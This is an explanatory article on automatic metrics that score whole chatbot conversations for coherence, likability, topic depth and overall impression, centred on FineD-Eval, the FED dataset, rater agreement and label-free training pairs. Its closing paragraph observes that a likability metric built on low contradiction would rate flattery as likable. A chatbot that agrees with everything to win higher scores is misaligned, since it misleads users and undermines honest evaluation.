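# Scoring chatbot conversations automatically for coherence, likability, topic depth and overall impression

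## What it means to score a whole conversation

A dialogue-level metric is a program that scores the quality of a finished conversation between a person and a chatbot. The chatbots are open-domain, meaning they chat about whatever the user brings up, so there is no completed task, such as a restaurant booking, to show whether the conversation went well. The metric gives a separate score for each of several qualities, or dimensions, such as coherence, likability and topic depth, and usually one more for the conversation as a whole. People judge conversations better than these metrics do, but human evaluation is slow and expensive. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) notes that researchers therefore tend to save human evaluation for the end of a project and rely on automatic scores until then.

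A dataset holds *n* conversations. Several people rate each conversation *d* on a dimension *q*, and the average of their ratings is *r*(*d*, *q*). A metric for *q* takes *d*, without a reference answer, and outputs a score *s*(*d*, *q*). To test the metric, the tester computes the correlation between the *n* scores and the *n* average ratings, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the two lists agree. The two lists don't need to share a scale, so the metric may run from 0 to 1 while the raters use 1 to 5.

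*FineD-Eval* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2022) defines the task this way and is the main example here. It trains three sub-metrics, for coherence, likability and topic depth, without human labels and merges them into a combined score. The paper covers every stage from choosing the dimensions to testing against human raters, so it is a good point of comparison for earlier and later metrics.

### What the raters answer

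Automatic scoring aims to match people's answers to a set of questions about a conversation. For *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) had crowdworkers read a whole conversation and then answer the questions below, among others. The rated conversations make up the FED dataset, which much later work uses.

| Dimension | Question | Possible answers |
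|---|---|---|
| Coherence | "Throughout the dialog, is the system coherent and maintain a good conversation flow?" | No, somewhat, yes, not applicable |
| Likability | "Does the system display a likeable personality?" | No, somewhat, yes, not applicable |
| Topic depth | "Does the system discuss topics in depth?" | No, somewhat, yes, not applicable |
| Overall impression | "Overall impression of the dialog?" | 1 to 5 |

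Raters answer a separate question about overall impression, and their answer is not computed from those for coherence, likability and topic depth. A rater may weigh these three qualities in any way, or base the answer on something else entirely.

A conversation can score well on one dimension and poorly on others. Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a week in Lisbon, and the chatbot replies that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal. Asked whether it likes to travel, it says that it does not travel. Asked what it does like, it says that it likes answering questions. The person remarks that this sounds a little lonely, and the chatbot replies that it is not lonely. Every reply fits the message before it, so a fair rater would answer "yes" on coherence. The same rater would probably answer "no" on likability and topic depth, since after four exchanges they have not discussed Lisbon or anything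 else in depth. An overall impression of 2 out of 5 seems about right.

Real conversations show the same pattern. In one from the FED dataset, which Zhang and colleagues reprint, a chatbot says it eats only kebabs because the meat keeps its machinery going, then offers friendship because it is good to have many friends. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters gave the conversation 0.8 for coherence, 0.3 for likability, 0.2 for topic depth and 0.4 overall. A reader who saw only one of these scores could not tell that the conversation was coherent but shallow and not very likable.

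### Why a model answer does not help

The older way to score generated text is to compare it with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same input. BLEU, a standard score in machine translation, counts the word sequences that the two texts share, and its usual version, BLEU-4, counts sequences of up to four words. This method suits translation fairly well because good translations of a sentence resemble one another, but good replies in a chat need not be similar.

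*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one speaker suggests seeing a film. The reference reply declines and asks for something more active, while a chatbot's reply accepts with pleasure and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are good, but the chatbot's gets a BLEU score of 0. A survey in which volunteers rated replies from 1 to 5 showed that the problem is general. BLEU-4 correlated with their ratings at 0.34 on Twitter conversations and at 0.12 on conversations from a technical help forum, and chance could easily produce the second figure. When the researchers split the volunteers at random into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95, so people largely agreed on which replies were sensible.

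Word overlap has some use because it can catch replies full of irrelevant words. Yeh and colleagues found that BLEU-4's correlation with human scores reached about 0.30 on two of three sets of replies from simple early models. On three sets that included replies from stronger chatbots, the correlation stayed between 0.00 and 0.18. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022), BLEU-4 correlated with human evaluation at −0.88, so higher overlap went with lower human scores.

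More references would help somewhat, but nobody can write down every good reply to a remark about Lisbon. In a live conversation, what the user types next depends on what the chatbot has just produced, so no reference exists for that particular conversation. This is why there is interest in reference-free metrics, which compute a score from the conversation alone.

### One reply at a time, or the whole conversation

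Most reference-free metrics work at the turn level, scoring one chatbot reply given the conversation so far. To score a whole conversation with such a metric, one averages the scores of all the chatbot's replies. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) describes this kind of scoring as still the dominant practice.

Some faults do not belong to any one reply. When a topic never develops, for example, each reply may be reasonable on its own. Other faults occur in a single reply but are apparent only when it is compared with much earlier turns, as when the chatbot asks about pets for the second time, contradicts a statement it made six turns ago, or drops a condition that the user had set. A turn-level metric receives the earlier turns, so in principle it could detect these faults. According to Zhang and colleagues, it tends not to, because such metrics do not model how the utterances depend on one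 another.

Averaging reply scores dilutes the errors that the metric does catch. If nine replies score 5 and a tenth, which contradicts the first, scores 1, the average is still 4.6. *Soda-Eval* (2024) argues for taking the lowest reply score instead, since a conversation with a critical error can hardly be a good one. But under that rule, most of the conversations in its data received the same low score of 2.

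Human ratings are the best evidence that scores for single replies and whole conversations can differ. Mehri and Eskenazi had people rate three replies from each conversation and then the whole conversation. Some conversations were with Meena, a Google chatbot, and in others a human took the chatbot's part. Meena's replies got a higher average overall rating than the humans' (4.19 against 3.85), but its whole conversations got a lower one (4.11 against 4.60). Topic depth was among Meena's weakest points, at 2.28 on a scale from 1 to 3, against 2.78 for the humans. Since people rated only three replies from each conversation, which replies they happened to get may explain some of the gap, but it is hard to explain the reversal by that alone.

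Still, averaging turn scores works well enough in some settings. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a language model rated each exchange in mental-health chats for safety, and the averages closely tracked the scores for full conversations. Perhaps this is because a dangerous reply is usually dangerous on its own. Results for task-oriented dialogues are more mixed. *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023) reports a model that predicted whether experts had judged a dialogue good or bad. Its F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms, was 0.73 with turn-level signals alone and 0.81 with signals from the whole dialogue added.

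It also matters whose judgment the score is meant to predict. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) found that averaged human ratings of single turns agreed reasonably well with the overall judgments of outsiders who read the whole transcript, but not with those of the people who took part in the conversation. Later turns also counted more than early ones, which a plain average ignores.

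### Judging a metric by its ranking

Researchers usually test a metric with the Spearman correlation. For example, if people rate their overall impression of five conversations from 1 to 5, and a metric scores the same five between 0 and 1, the correlation compares how the two sets of scores rank the conversations.

| Conversation | Average human rating | Human rank | Metric score | Metric rank | Difference in rank | Squared |
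|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 1 | 0.48 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 4.2 | 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3.4 | 3 | 0.55 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2.8 | 4 | 0.40 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1.6 | 5 | 0.12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6. When there are no ties, the formula for *n* conversations is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)).

With *n* = 5 the denominator is 5 × 24 = 120, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. If the two rankings were identical, the sum would be 0 and ρ would be 1. If one were the exact reverse of the other, the sum would be 40 and ρ would be −1. Because the formula squares the differences, one large error lowers ρ far more than several small ones. A metric that ranked B, C and D correctly but swapped the best and worst conversations would score −0.6.

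Five conversations are far too few for a real test. Of the 120 possible orders of five items, 14 give a correlation of 0.7 or higher, so a random ordering would do as well as this metric about once in nine tries. Human-rated benchmarks contain at least a hundred conversations, and often thousands.

One way to interpret a correlation of 0.2 or 0.65 is to draw two conversations at random and check how often the metric puts them in the same order as the raters do. In the example above, it does so for eight of the ten possible pairs. If human ratings and metric scores follow a joint bell curve, which is a simplification, a Spearman correlation of 0.2 corresponds to the right order in about 57% of pairs, and 0.65 to about 73%, compared with 50% for random ordering. Under the same assumption, these percentages also show how often a conversation in the metric's top half is in the raters' top half.

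If a metric has a correlation of 0.2 with human ratings, sorting chat logs by its scores and reading only the top of the list is slightly better than reading at random. At 0.65, the list is useful for finding conversations worth a look, but roughly one pair in four is still in the wrong order, so the metric is too unreliable to choose between two particular conversations. The correlation for FineD-Eval's combined score is close to one value or the other, depending on the benchmark.

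### How closely the raters agree

A correlation with human ratings is only as useful as the ratings are reliable. Inter-annotator agreement measures how closely people who rate the same conversations agree. Mehri and Eskenazi computed it by correlating each person's ratings with the average of the other people's ratings of the same conversations. They got between 0.81 and 0.84 for coherence, likability, topic depth and overall impression, which is high for such loosely defined questions.

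The figures slightly overstate how much the raters agreed. Before computing them, the researchers dropped the rating furthest from the average of the five if it was more than half a standard deviation away. The furthest rating is always further away than that unless all five are the same, so the rule removed one rating from every question on which the raters were not unanimous.

Another benchmark, DSTC9-Interactive, has 2,200 conversations with three raters for each. Zhang and colleagues report agreement of only 0.56 to 0.59 on it, depending on the dimension. A metric with a correlation of 0.55 would therefore be about as good as a typical rater on DSTC9-Interactive, but well short of one on the FED dataset.

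An automatic scorer can track the average human rating better than most individual raters do, because a single rater is inconsistent and has personal tastes. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024), which compares language models with human raters on 20 datasets, treats agreement among raters as an upper bound. It estimates this bound from the correlation between single raters and the pooled ratings, and gets 0.61 for one set of chatbot replies and 0.56 for another. But on a set of recipes with an estimated bound of 0.65, one model reached 0.78. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) distinguishes the level of a typical individual rater, which a good scorer may pass, from the limit for an ideal scorer, which comes from the reliability of the average over all the raters.

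Low agreement can come from careless raters, from a vague question, or from people who like different things in a chatbot. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, add that a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean a metric is bad, since the metric and the raters may be measuring different aspects of quality. That is a fair warning, but when a metric's correlation with human ratings is 0.2 on conversations where one rater's agreement with the others is 0.57, the metric probably accounts for most of the gap.

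## Choosing which dimensions to score

There is no standard list of dimensions for scoring conversations. In their report on a 2021 US National Science Foundation workshop, Mehri and colleagues note that large rating projects often define a new scheme, and that researchers use "fluency", "readability" and "grammaticality" for the same thing. Each added question also raises the cost and makes the raters' job harder, so most projects leave something out. To choose FineD-Eval's three dimensions, Zhang and colleagues checked which of the ten qualities that people had judged in the FED dataset got similar ratings.

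### The ratings in the FED dataset

Mehri and Eskenazi built the dataset from 124 conversations that Meena's makers had published. In 40 of them a person chats with Meena, in 44 with Mitsuku, a chatbot that won the Loebner Prize in 2018, and in 40 with another person who plays the chatbot's role. Zhang and colleagues count 125 conversations, 41 of them between two people.

Five workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read each conversation. The researchers had replaced the chatbots' names with "System", so the workers did not know which chatbot they were rating. Each worker answered eleven questions about the whole conversation, one on overall impression and ten on separate qualities. The ten qualities were coherence, likability, topic depth, and whether the chatbot recovers from errors, stays consistent, varies its replies, understands the user, adapts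 to the user's interests, gives information and asks questions.

The table gives the agreement among workers, the average rating for each kind of partner, and a percentage from a regression that the next part explains. Ratings run from 1 to 3, except for consistency (0 to 1) and overall impression (1 to 5).

| Quality | Agreement | Mitsuku | Meena | Humans | Regression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
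| Likeable | 0.838 | 2.10 | 2.61 | 2.97 | 12.03 |
| Understanding | 0.809 | 2.23 | 2.86 | 2.98 | 11.01 |
| Coherent | 0.809 | 2.20 | 2.88 | 2.94 | 10.95 |
| Topic depth | 0.833 | 1.80 | 2.28 | 2.78 | 10.51 |
| Flexible | 0.816 | 2.22 | 2.72 | 2.97 | 10.34 |
| Diverse | 0.789 | 2.23 | 2.46 | 2.88 | 10.09 |
| Inquisitive | 0.769 | 2.35 | 2.76 | 2.88 | 9.50 |
| Error recovery | 0.840 | 2.22 | 2.69 | 2.86 | 9.15 |
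| Informative | 0.806 | 2.10 | 2.60 | 2.85 | 8.00 |
| Consistent | 0.562 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 7.92 |
| Overall impression | 0.830 | 3.10 | 4.11 | 4.60 | |

Workers agreed much less on consistency than on anything else. Mehri and Eskenazi suspect this is because workers could not choose "somewhat" for that question. Removing outlying ratings inflates these agreement figures, and the way the correlation was calculated may inflate them too. According to the results caption, each worker's ratings were compared with the average of the other workers, but according to the main text, that average included the worker's own rating, which would raise the correlation.

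Humans score higher than Meena, and Meena higher than Mitsuku, on every question, but the gaps differ a lot. Meena trails the humans clearly on topic depth but by only 0.06 on coherence, so by 2020 people's coherence scores were hardly higher than a good chatbot's. Mehri and colleagues expected the useful dimensions to change as chatbots improved, since early ones struggled with fluency and relevance and later ones much less.

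### What the regression on overall impression can tell

Mehri and Eskenazi wanted to know which qualities matter most to the overall impression. They fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the overall rating by multiplying each of the ten other ratings by a weight and adding up the results. They then turned the weights *w*₁ to *w*₁₀ into percentages with a function called the softmax:

share of quality *i* = e^*wᵢ* / (e^*w*₁ + … + e^*w*₁₀)

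Likeable ranks highest at 12.0%, followed by understanding (11.0%), coherent (10.9%) and topic depth (10.5%). Consistent ranks lowest at 7.9%. Mehri and Eskenazi conclude that improving a chatbot's coherence, likability and understanding of the user is most likely to improve the overall impression.

Likability's 12.0% is not its share of the overall impression, because a softmax does not preserve the proportions between weights. If likability alone determined the overall rating, with a weight of 1 and the other nine qualities at 0, the softmax would give likability 23% and each of the others 8.5%, or 77% between them. Adding the same amount to every weight also leaves the percentages unchanged, so ten weights of 0.01 and ten weights of 5 both come out as 10% each.

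The softmax preserves the order of the weights and the differences between them. The largest and smallest percentages, 12.03% and 7.92%, imply a gap of 0.42 between the corresponding weights. Whether that gap is large depends on the size of the weights, which can't be recovered from the percentages. If the workers' ratings were not rescaled before the regression, the weights for consistency and likability are also not directly comparable, because consistency ratings span one point and likability ratings span two.

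A better formula would not solve the whole problem, because the ten ratings are correlated. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, explains that uncorrelated predictors have a unique share of importance each, while correlated ones do not. Take two predictors, coherence with a weight of 0.5 and understanding with a weight of 0.3, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Let them correlate at 0.83, the figure that Zhang and colleagues report for these two qualities on the FED dataset. Together they explain

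0.5² + 0.3² + 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.83 = 0.589

units of variance in the overall rating. The middle term, 0.249, belongs to both. If an analyst enters coherence first, it explains 0.561 and understanding adds only 0.028. In the opposite order, understanding explains 0.511 and coherence adds 0.078. Understanding's share of the explained variance is therefore 5% or 87%, depending on the order.

Grömping compares two ways to handle this. One averages over all possible orders, which here gives coherence 54% and understanding 46%. The other weights the orders according to the data, which gives 74% and 26%. Both are defensible. The softmax gives 55% and 45%, but it would give the same shares for weights of 0.2 and 0, where the second quality adds nothing to the prediction. Some statisticians require that a predictor with a weight of zero receive a share of zero. Grömping doubts that this is always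 sensible for correlated predictors, but every method in Grömping's comparison meets the requirement when the predictors are uncorrelated, and the softmax fails it even then. Kraha, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Tools to Support Interpreting Multiple Regression in the Face of Multicollinearity*, recommend looking at several indices together instead of relying on one.

The regression is weak evidence because no quality stands far above the rest, and with 124 conversations and ten correlated ratings, a new sample could easily reorder qualities that are half a percentage point apart. Its results fit reasonably well with FineD-Eval's choice, since coherence, likability and topic depth are all among the top four.

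The weights may also vary from rater to rater. In *USR* (2020), an earlier paper on single replies by the same two researchers, raters gave different weights to the same five qualities when they judged overall quality. Even so, scores from a regression on the five ratings correlated with the actual overall ratings at 0.965. Mehri and Eskenazi take this as a sign that the five qualities leave out little of importance. The correlation could also be high because raters form a general opinion of a reply first and then answer all the questions accordingly.

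### From ten qualities to three

Zhang and colleagues wanted dimensions that overlap as little as possible, so that three scores would give more information than one. They computed the Spearman correlation between every pair of qualities in the FED dataset. The correlations ran from 0.38 to 0.88, so no two qualities were independent. They set 0.75 as the threshold for a strong correlation and sorted the ten qualities into six groups.

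| Group | Qualities | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Coherence, understanding | Coherence kept |
| Likability | Likability, flexibility, informativeness | Likability kept |
| Topic depth | Topic depth, diversity, informativeness | Topic depth kept |
| Consistency | Consistency | Dropped |
| Inquisitiveness | Inquisitiveness | Dropped |
| Error recovery | Error recovery | Dropped |

Coherence and understanding correlate at 0.83. Likability correlates at 0.82 with both flexibility and informativeness, and topic depth correlates at 0.84 with informativeness and at 0.80 with diversity. The other three qualities do not correlate strongly with any other quality, so each forms its own group.

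Three filters then shorten the list. The first keeps only qualities that correlate above 0.75 with overall impression, on the assumption that these influence it most. The second removes qualities with an inter-annotator agreement below 0.6, which excludes only consistency. The third removes qualities that raters often marked "not applicable". Raters did this for error recovery 25% of the time, presumably because many conversations contained no errors. Inquisitiveness passes the second and third filters, so it must have failed the first.

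Zhang and colleagues also wanted one dimension from each remaining group, and none that belongs to two groups, which rules out informativeness. Coherence and understanding have the same rater agreement, 0.809, and the "not applicable" answers don't separate them either. The choice also had a practical reason, since chatbot researchers already work hard on making chatbots coherent, engaging and knowledgeable.

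### How well the choice holds up

The grouping is weakest for informativeness, which belongs to both the likability group and the topic depth group. Linking every pair of dimensions with a correlation above 0.75 would merge the two groups and leave FineD-Eval with two main dimensions instead of three. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people generally like knowledgeable chatbots, and they admit that the groups are not fully separate. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.81 would also change the grouping, because diversity would lose its only strong correlation and become a seventh group.

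A question can also correlate weakly with the others because raters answered it erratically. Suppose two questions measure the same thing, but the averaged answers to one have a reliability of 0.9 and those to the other 0.5. Their expected correlation is the square root of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.67, so they would count as separate dimensions under the 0.75 rule. Raters agreed least by far on consistency, which may partly explain why it appears independent of the other qualities.

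The problem with the agreement filter is that its result depends on the dataset. DSTC9-Interactive has the same eleven questions, but agreement was below 0.6 on all of them, so the cutoff would have removed every dimension, including coherence, likability and topic depth. Consistency had the highest agreement of the eleven, which suggests that people can judge it about as well as anything else, and that something about the FED question, perhaps the missing "somewhat", caused the low agreement on FED.

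Consistency, inquisitiveness and error recovery still matter. Zhang and colleagues call consistency and inquisitiveness "equally important" and leave them for future work. FineD-Eval would penalize a chatbot for contradicting itself only if the contradiction lowered one of the three scores.

### When one opinion answers every question

Scores on different questions can correlate because of a halo effect, in which a rater's general opinion of something influences their answers to specific questions about it. A reader who enjoyed a conversation may tick "yes" for coherence, likability and depth without thinking hard about any of them.

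A small model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a rater's answer to every question is

0.9 × general liking + 0.44 × something specific to the question,

where all the parts have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent of one another. The numbers 0.9 and 0.44 are called loadings, and their squares add up to 1 (allowing for rounding). Two questions have only the general liking in common, so they correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That is well above FineD-Eval's threshold, although the specific parts are entirely unrelated. If the loadings on general liking varied between about 0.6 and 0.94, the correlations would run from roughly 0.38 to 0.88, the same range as in the FED dataset.

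The published correlations allow a rough check of whether a single common factor explains the scores. Diversity and topic depth correlate at 0.80, topic depth and informativeness at 0.84, and informativeness and likability at 0.82. If there were only one factor, diversity and likability should correlate at 0.80 × 0.82 / 0.84 = 0.78. Zhang and colleagues found that diversity correlates strongly only with topic depth, so the actual correlation is below 0.75. This is only weak evidence against a single factor, because with 125 conversations chance can shift a correlation of this size by about 0.07 either way.

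High correlations between the ten qualities can also arise without a halo effect. The FED dataset mixes conversations from a weak chatbot, a better one and humans, and the humans may really be better at everything. Such a mixture makes the ten scores rise and fall together even if every rater judges each quality separately. Computing the correlations within each of the three sets of conversations would remove the part that comes from mixing them.

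Conversations between two people avoid the problem of mixing chatbots. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers rate 200 such conversations, in which one person recommends films to another. They recruited 124 workers, removed 7 for careless work, and collected at least four ratings per conversation on each of 18 qualities. Thirteen of the qualities fell into three tight clusters, the tightest being satisfaction, trust, intention to use the system and intention to buy. Müller and colleagues conclude that most of the ratings reduce to one general judgment of quality. Some of this overlap is probably real, since a recommender who understands the request tends to give more useful suggestions.

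The other five qualities, including humanness and rapport, were more distinct, and Müller and colleagues suggest keeping such social qualities as separate questions. But these five also had the lowest reliability, between 0.41 and 0.59 for the averaged ratings, compared with 0.69 for accuracy and satisfaction. Noise could explain part of their independence here too.

The FED correlations are high for the field. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) compares human ratings on several text-generation tasks and finds that most pairs of criteria correlate below 0.5. The highest correlation, 0.76, is between interestingness and enjoyability in dialogue. How researchers collect ratings may affect these correlations. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a contest for programs that turn structured data into sentences.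 The organisers collected ratings of quality and naturalness separately to reduce the correlation between them, and raters saw the underlying data only when they judged quality. The FED workers, by contrast, answered all eleven questions about a conversation together.

Experiments that deliberately change a chatbot give better evidence that the dimensions differ. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) varied how often a chatbot repeated itself, how specific its words were, how closely its replies related to the user's last message and how many questions it asked. More than 100 crowdworkers tested each of the 28 versions, chatting for six turns and then rating the conversation. When the chatbot used rarer words, people found it more interesting and a better listener, but less fluent and less sensible. A pure halo effect would have moved all the ratings in the same direction.

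### Other ways to divide quality

See and colleagues also divided quality differently, asking about eight aspects. Four were things they expected their changes to improve (avoiding repetition, interestingness, listening and inquisitiveness), two were types of error (lack of fluency and failure to make sense), and two measured overall quality (humanness and engagingness). No single aspect matches coherence, the broadest of FineD-Eval's dimensions, but making sense, listening and avoiding repetition each cover part of it. The ratings later became a benchmark for testing metrics.

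Inquisitiveness is one of these aspects, but more of it is not always better. The question about it had four possible answers, of which the third was the best and the fourth meant too many questions. People found the chatbot most engaging when about 66% of its replies contained a question, but thought it listened best at about 49%. A metric that simply rewards more inquisitiveness would score this wrongly, which is another reason why the quality is hard to add to FineD-Eval.

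A more radical alternative to asking for impressions is to count specific behaviours. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) proposes ABC-Eval, in which people go through a conversation reply by reply and answer 16 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply contradicts something the chatbot said earlier, ignores the user, or shows an understanding of the user's emotions. The score for each behaviour is the proportion of replies that show it. Raters first practised on three conversations with known answers, and those who made too many mistakes on the third could not continue.

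Finch and colleagues collected 400 conversations, 100 with each of four chatbots. People evaluated every conversation with ABC-Eval, with 1-to-5 ratings of the whole conversation and of each reply, and by choosing the better of two conversations. A second person repeated the evaluations for 100 conversations. People agreed better on most of the ABC-Eval behaviours than on most of the ratings. Behaviours related to emotional understanding, relevance and consistency were good predictors of the ratings given by the people who had chatted with the chatbots, and common-sense errors were among the strongest predictors. The amount of knowledge a chatbot showed was a weak predictor.

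Consistency is one of the qualities that FineD-Eval dropped. Finch and colleagues compared four chatbots, using 32 conversations per chatbot, and checked how many of the six pairs differed significantly on each measure. Five pairs differed in their number of self-contradictions, while two differed in 1-to-5 ratings of consistency for the whole conversation. Consistency may therefore be better measured by counting contradictions than by rating the whole conversation.

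Finch and colleagues also found that ratings of whole conversations overlapped more than the other measures did, so each rating added little to the rest. The study design may have contributed to this. One person rated all eight qualities of a conversation in a single task, while the behaviours and the ratings of single replies were each spread over eight separate tasks. That makes a halo effect more likely in the whole-conversation ratings, and it is unclear from this comparison how much of the overlap would remain if a different person rated each quality.

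However, counting took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 2.8 minutes for the eight whole-conversation ratings. Counting is also less useful for rare behaviours. The four chatbots were hardly ever insulting or vulgar, so counting such replies did not distinguish any pair of them. All four date from 2021 or earlier, and counts of some other errors may be just as uninformative about newer chatbots. A 2025 challenge on newer chatbots used ten rated dimensions instead.

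### Whether to keep an overall rating

Mehri and colleagues argue that researchers should move away from overall ratings because there is no universal definition of a good conversation. A chatbot that books restaurant tables has to be accurate but need not be engaging, while nearly the reverse is true of a chatbot meant for small talk. They suspect that people mostly agree about specific qualities, such as relevance, but disagree about how to combine them. An overall rating mixes the qualities in proportions that depend on the dataset and the rater, so a metric trained or tested on such ratings has no clearly defined target. Mehri and colleagues would rather score each quality separately and let the user of the metric set the weights.

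In *What Makes a Good Conversation?* (2019), an interview study that shares its main title with a paper by See and colleagues, people said they valued mutual understanding, trust, active listening and humour, and how much these mattered depended on the purpose of the conversation and on the other person. For task-oriented chatbots, *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports only fair agreement on overall impression, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.412 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The researchers classed 8 of the 40 conversations as subjective because raters were so divided on them.

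Two overall questions can also measure different things. In See and colleagues' study, the best chatbots came close to humans on engagingness but not on humanness, so whether they were nearly as good as people depends on the question. FineD-Eval has this problem too, because its first filter selects dimensions by their correlation with one particular overall question.

In the FED dataset, people agreed more about the overall impression (0.830) than about seven of the ten individual qualities, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the disagreement comes from how people combine the qualities. Agreement on overall quality in *USR* was also fairly high, at 0.71 and 0.66 on two sets of replies, and Mehri and Eskenazi thought that asking for an overall impression might smooth over ambiguities in the specific questions. Even Finch and colleagues, who designed ABC-Eval, consider a single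 rating of the whole conversation perhaps the cheapest and most robust way to measure overall quality, and recommend counting behaviours in addition to it.

An overall rating can also capture qualities that the list of dimensions leaves out. For example, none of the ten FED questions mentions humour, but a rater who found a conversation funny can still give it a higher overall rating.

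## Making good and bad example conversations without human labels

A sub-metric needs thousands of examples to learn to tell coherent conversations from incoherent ones. The FED dataset is far too small for that, and researchers need it for testing. Zhang and colleagues therefore built FineD-Eval's training data from unrated conversations, which they paired so that they could assume one was better than the other on a given dimension. The sub-metric learns from this order alone to give the better conversation the higher score.

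The conversations come from two collections, neither of which involves a chatbot. DailyDialog has 11,118 training conversations on everyday subjects such as school, work and relationships, with about eight utterances each. ConvAI2 has 17,878 training conversations in which two people play characters from short profiles and get to know each other, with about fourteen utterances each.

Zhang and colleagues use five strategies to make the pairs. One damages conversations by shuffling their utterances. The other four leave the text unchanged and sort conversations by a proxy score, which is an existing model's output used to estimate the quality in question.

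| Dimension | What the strategy uses | Better conversations | Worse conversations | Number in DailyDialog (better / worse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Order of the utterances | Original order | Random order | 32,779 / 32,779 |
| Coherence | Average relevance of answers to questions | Above 0.99 | Below 0.85 | 16,122 / 4,606 |
| Likability | Average contradiction between neighbouring utterances | Below 0.20 | Above 0.40 | 9,387 / 6,001 |
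| Likability | Number of utterances with a positive emotion | All of them | Fewer than two | 4,752 / 8,738 |
| Topic depth | Average entailment between all pairs of utterances | Below 0.01 | Above 0.10 | 3,573 / 1,885 |

Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds by rule of thumb, so that both groups would be large enough, and left out the conversations that fell between them. Even the smallest groups give plenty of pairs, since 3,573 better and 1,885 worse conversations can form about 6.7 million. For each sub-metric and each collection, the researchers drew 100,000 pairs for training. (The paper gives the same two entailment counts for ConvAI2, which is probably a copying error, because no other counts match.)

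The two conversations in a sorted pair are usually about different things, so a sub-metric can learn differences unrelated to the dimension it is meant to score. If the worse group contains more shopping scenes, for example, the sub-metric may learn to give shopping conversations lower scores. Shuffling avoids this because the better and worse groups contain the same words.

### Shuffled lines and irrelevant answers

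It is fairly safe to assume that shuffling makes a conversation less coherent, and earlier research on dialogue coherence often relied on it. But a fully shuffled conversation can be recognised from almost any two neighbouring lines, and chatbots rarely fail like this because they write each reply in response to the message before it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) rejected full shuffling for *DynaEval*, an earlier metric by some of the same researchers, because such conversations are too easy to tell from the originals.

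The second coherence strategy is to find poor answers in real conversations. It is based on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people must be relevant to communicate effectively. Zhang and colleagues took conversations with more than four utterances and at least one question and answer. A model scored each answer between 0 and 1, and they averaged the scores over the conversation.

A conversation goes into the worse group if its average answer score is below 0.85 and into the better group if it is above 0.99. If one answer scores 0 and all the others score 1, a conversation with *n* questions averages (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.83 for six questions and 0.86 for seven. A single 0 therefore puts an otherwise perfect conversation in the worse group only if it has six questions or fewer. A conversation gets into the better group only if nearly every answer is close to perfect. With three questions,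 one answer at 0.95 is enough to keep it out.

The scoring model was originally meant for checking the output of a program that writes questions, according to *BERT-base-cased-qa-evaluator*, its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Half of the model's training examples were genuine questions with their answers. In the other half, the developer had swapped in an unrelated answer or copied part of the question into the answer. The model can therefore detect whether a question and an answer belong together, but not whether the answer is true. An answer that gives the wrong capital of Portugal would probably pass.

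Zhang and colleagues reprint an example from the worse group, with a score of 0.390. A shop assistant calls an item beautiful and adds "isn't it?", and the customer replies "One last question." The assistant answers "Oh, no" and explains that the shop sells everything as it is. The exchange is incoherent because the customer never asked the question. The researchers suspect that careless crowdworkers are responsible for vague and off-topic answers in such collections.

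### Disagreement and cheerfulness as signs of likability

Contradiction scoring relies on the similarity-attraction effect, people's tendency to like those who share their opinions. Zhang and colleagues measure disagreement with a natural language inference model, which estimates how likely it is that one sentence entails another (if the first is true, so is the second), contradicts it, or does neither. The score for a conversation of *k* utterances is the average contradiction score of its *k* − 1 neighbouring pairs.

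A conversation in a clothes shop scores 0.741, well above the threshold of 0.40. The shop assistant offers a skirt and then a blouse, and the customer answers "No, thank you" both times. Zhang and colleagues consider the customer uncooperative and argue that a chatbot with this personality could put users off. Perhaps it could, but the customer is polite and just doesn't need the clothes, so many raters would find nothing to dislike.

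Neighbouring utterances usually come from different speakers, so the score measures disagreement between the two speakers. It mostly misses a speaker who contradicts something they said earlier, which is the more common complaint about chatbots. It also does not account for who is right. A chatbot that corrects a user's mistake raises the contradiction score, while one that agrees with everything keeps it low, so a sub-metric that learned this rule accurately would rate flattery as likable.

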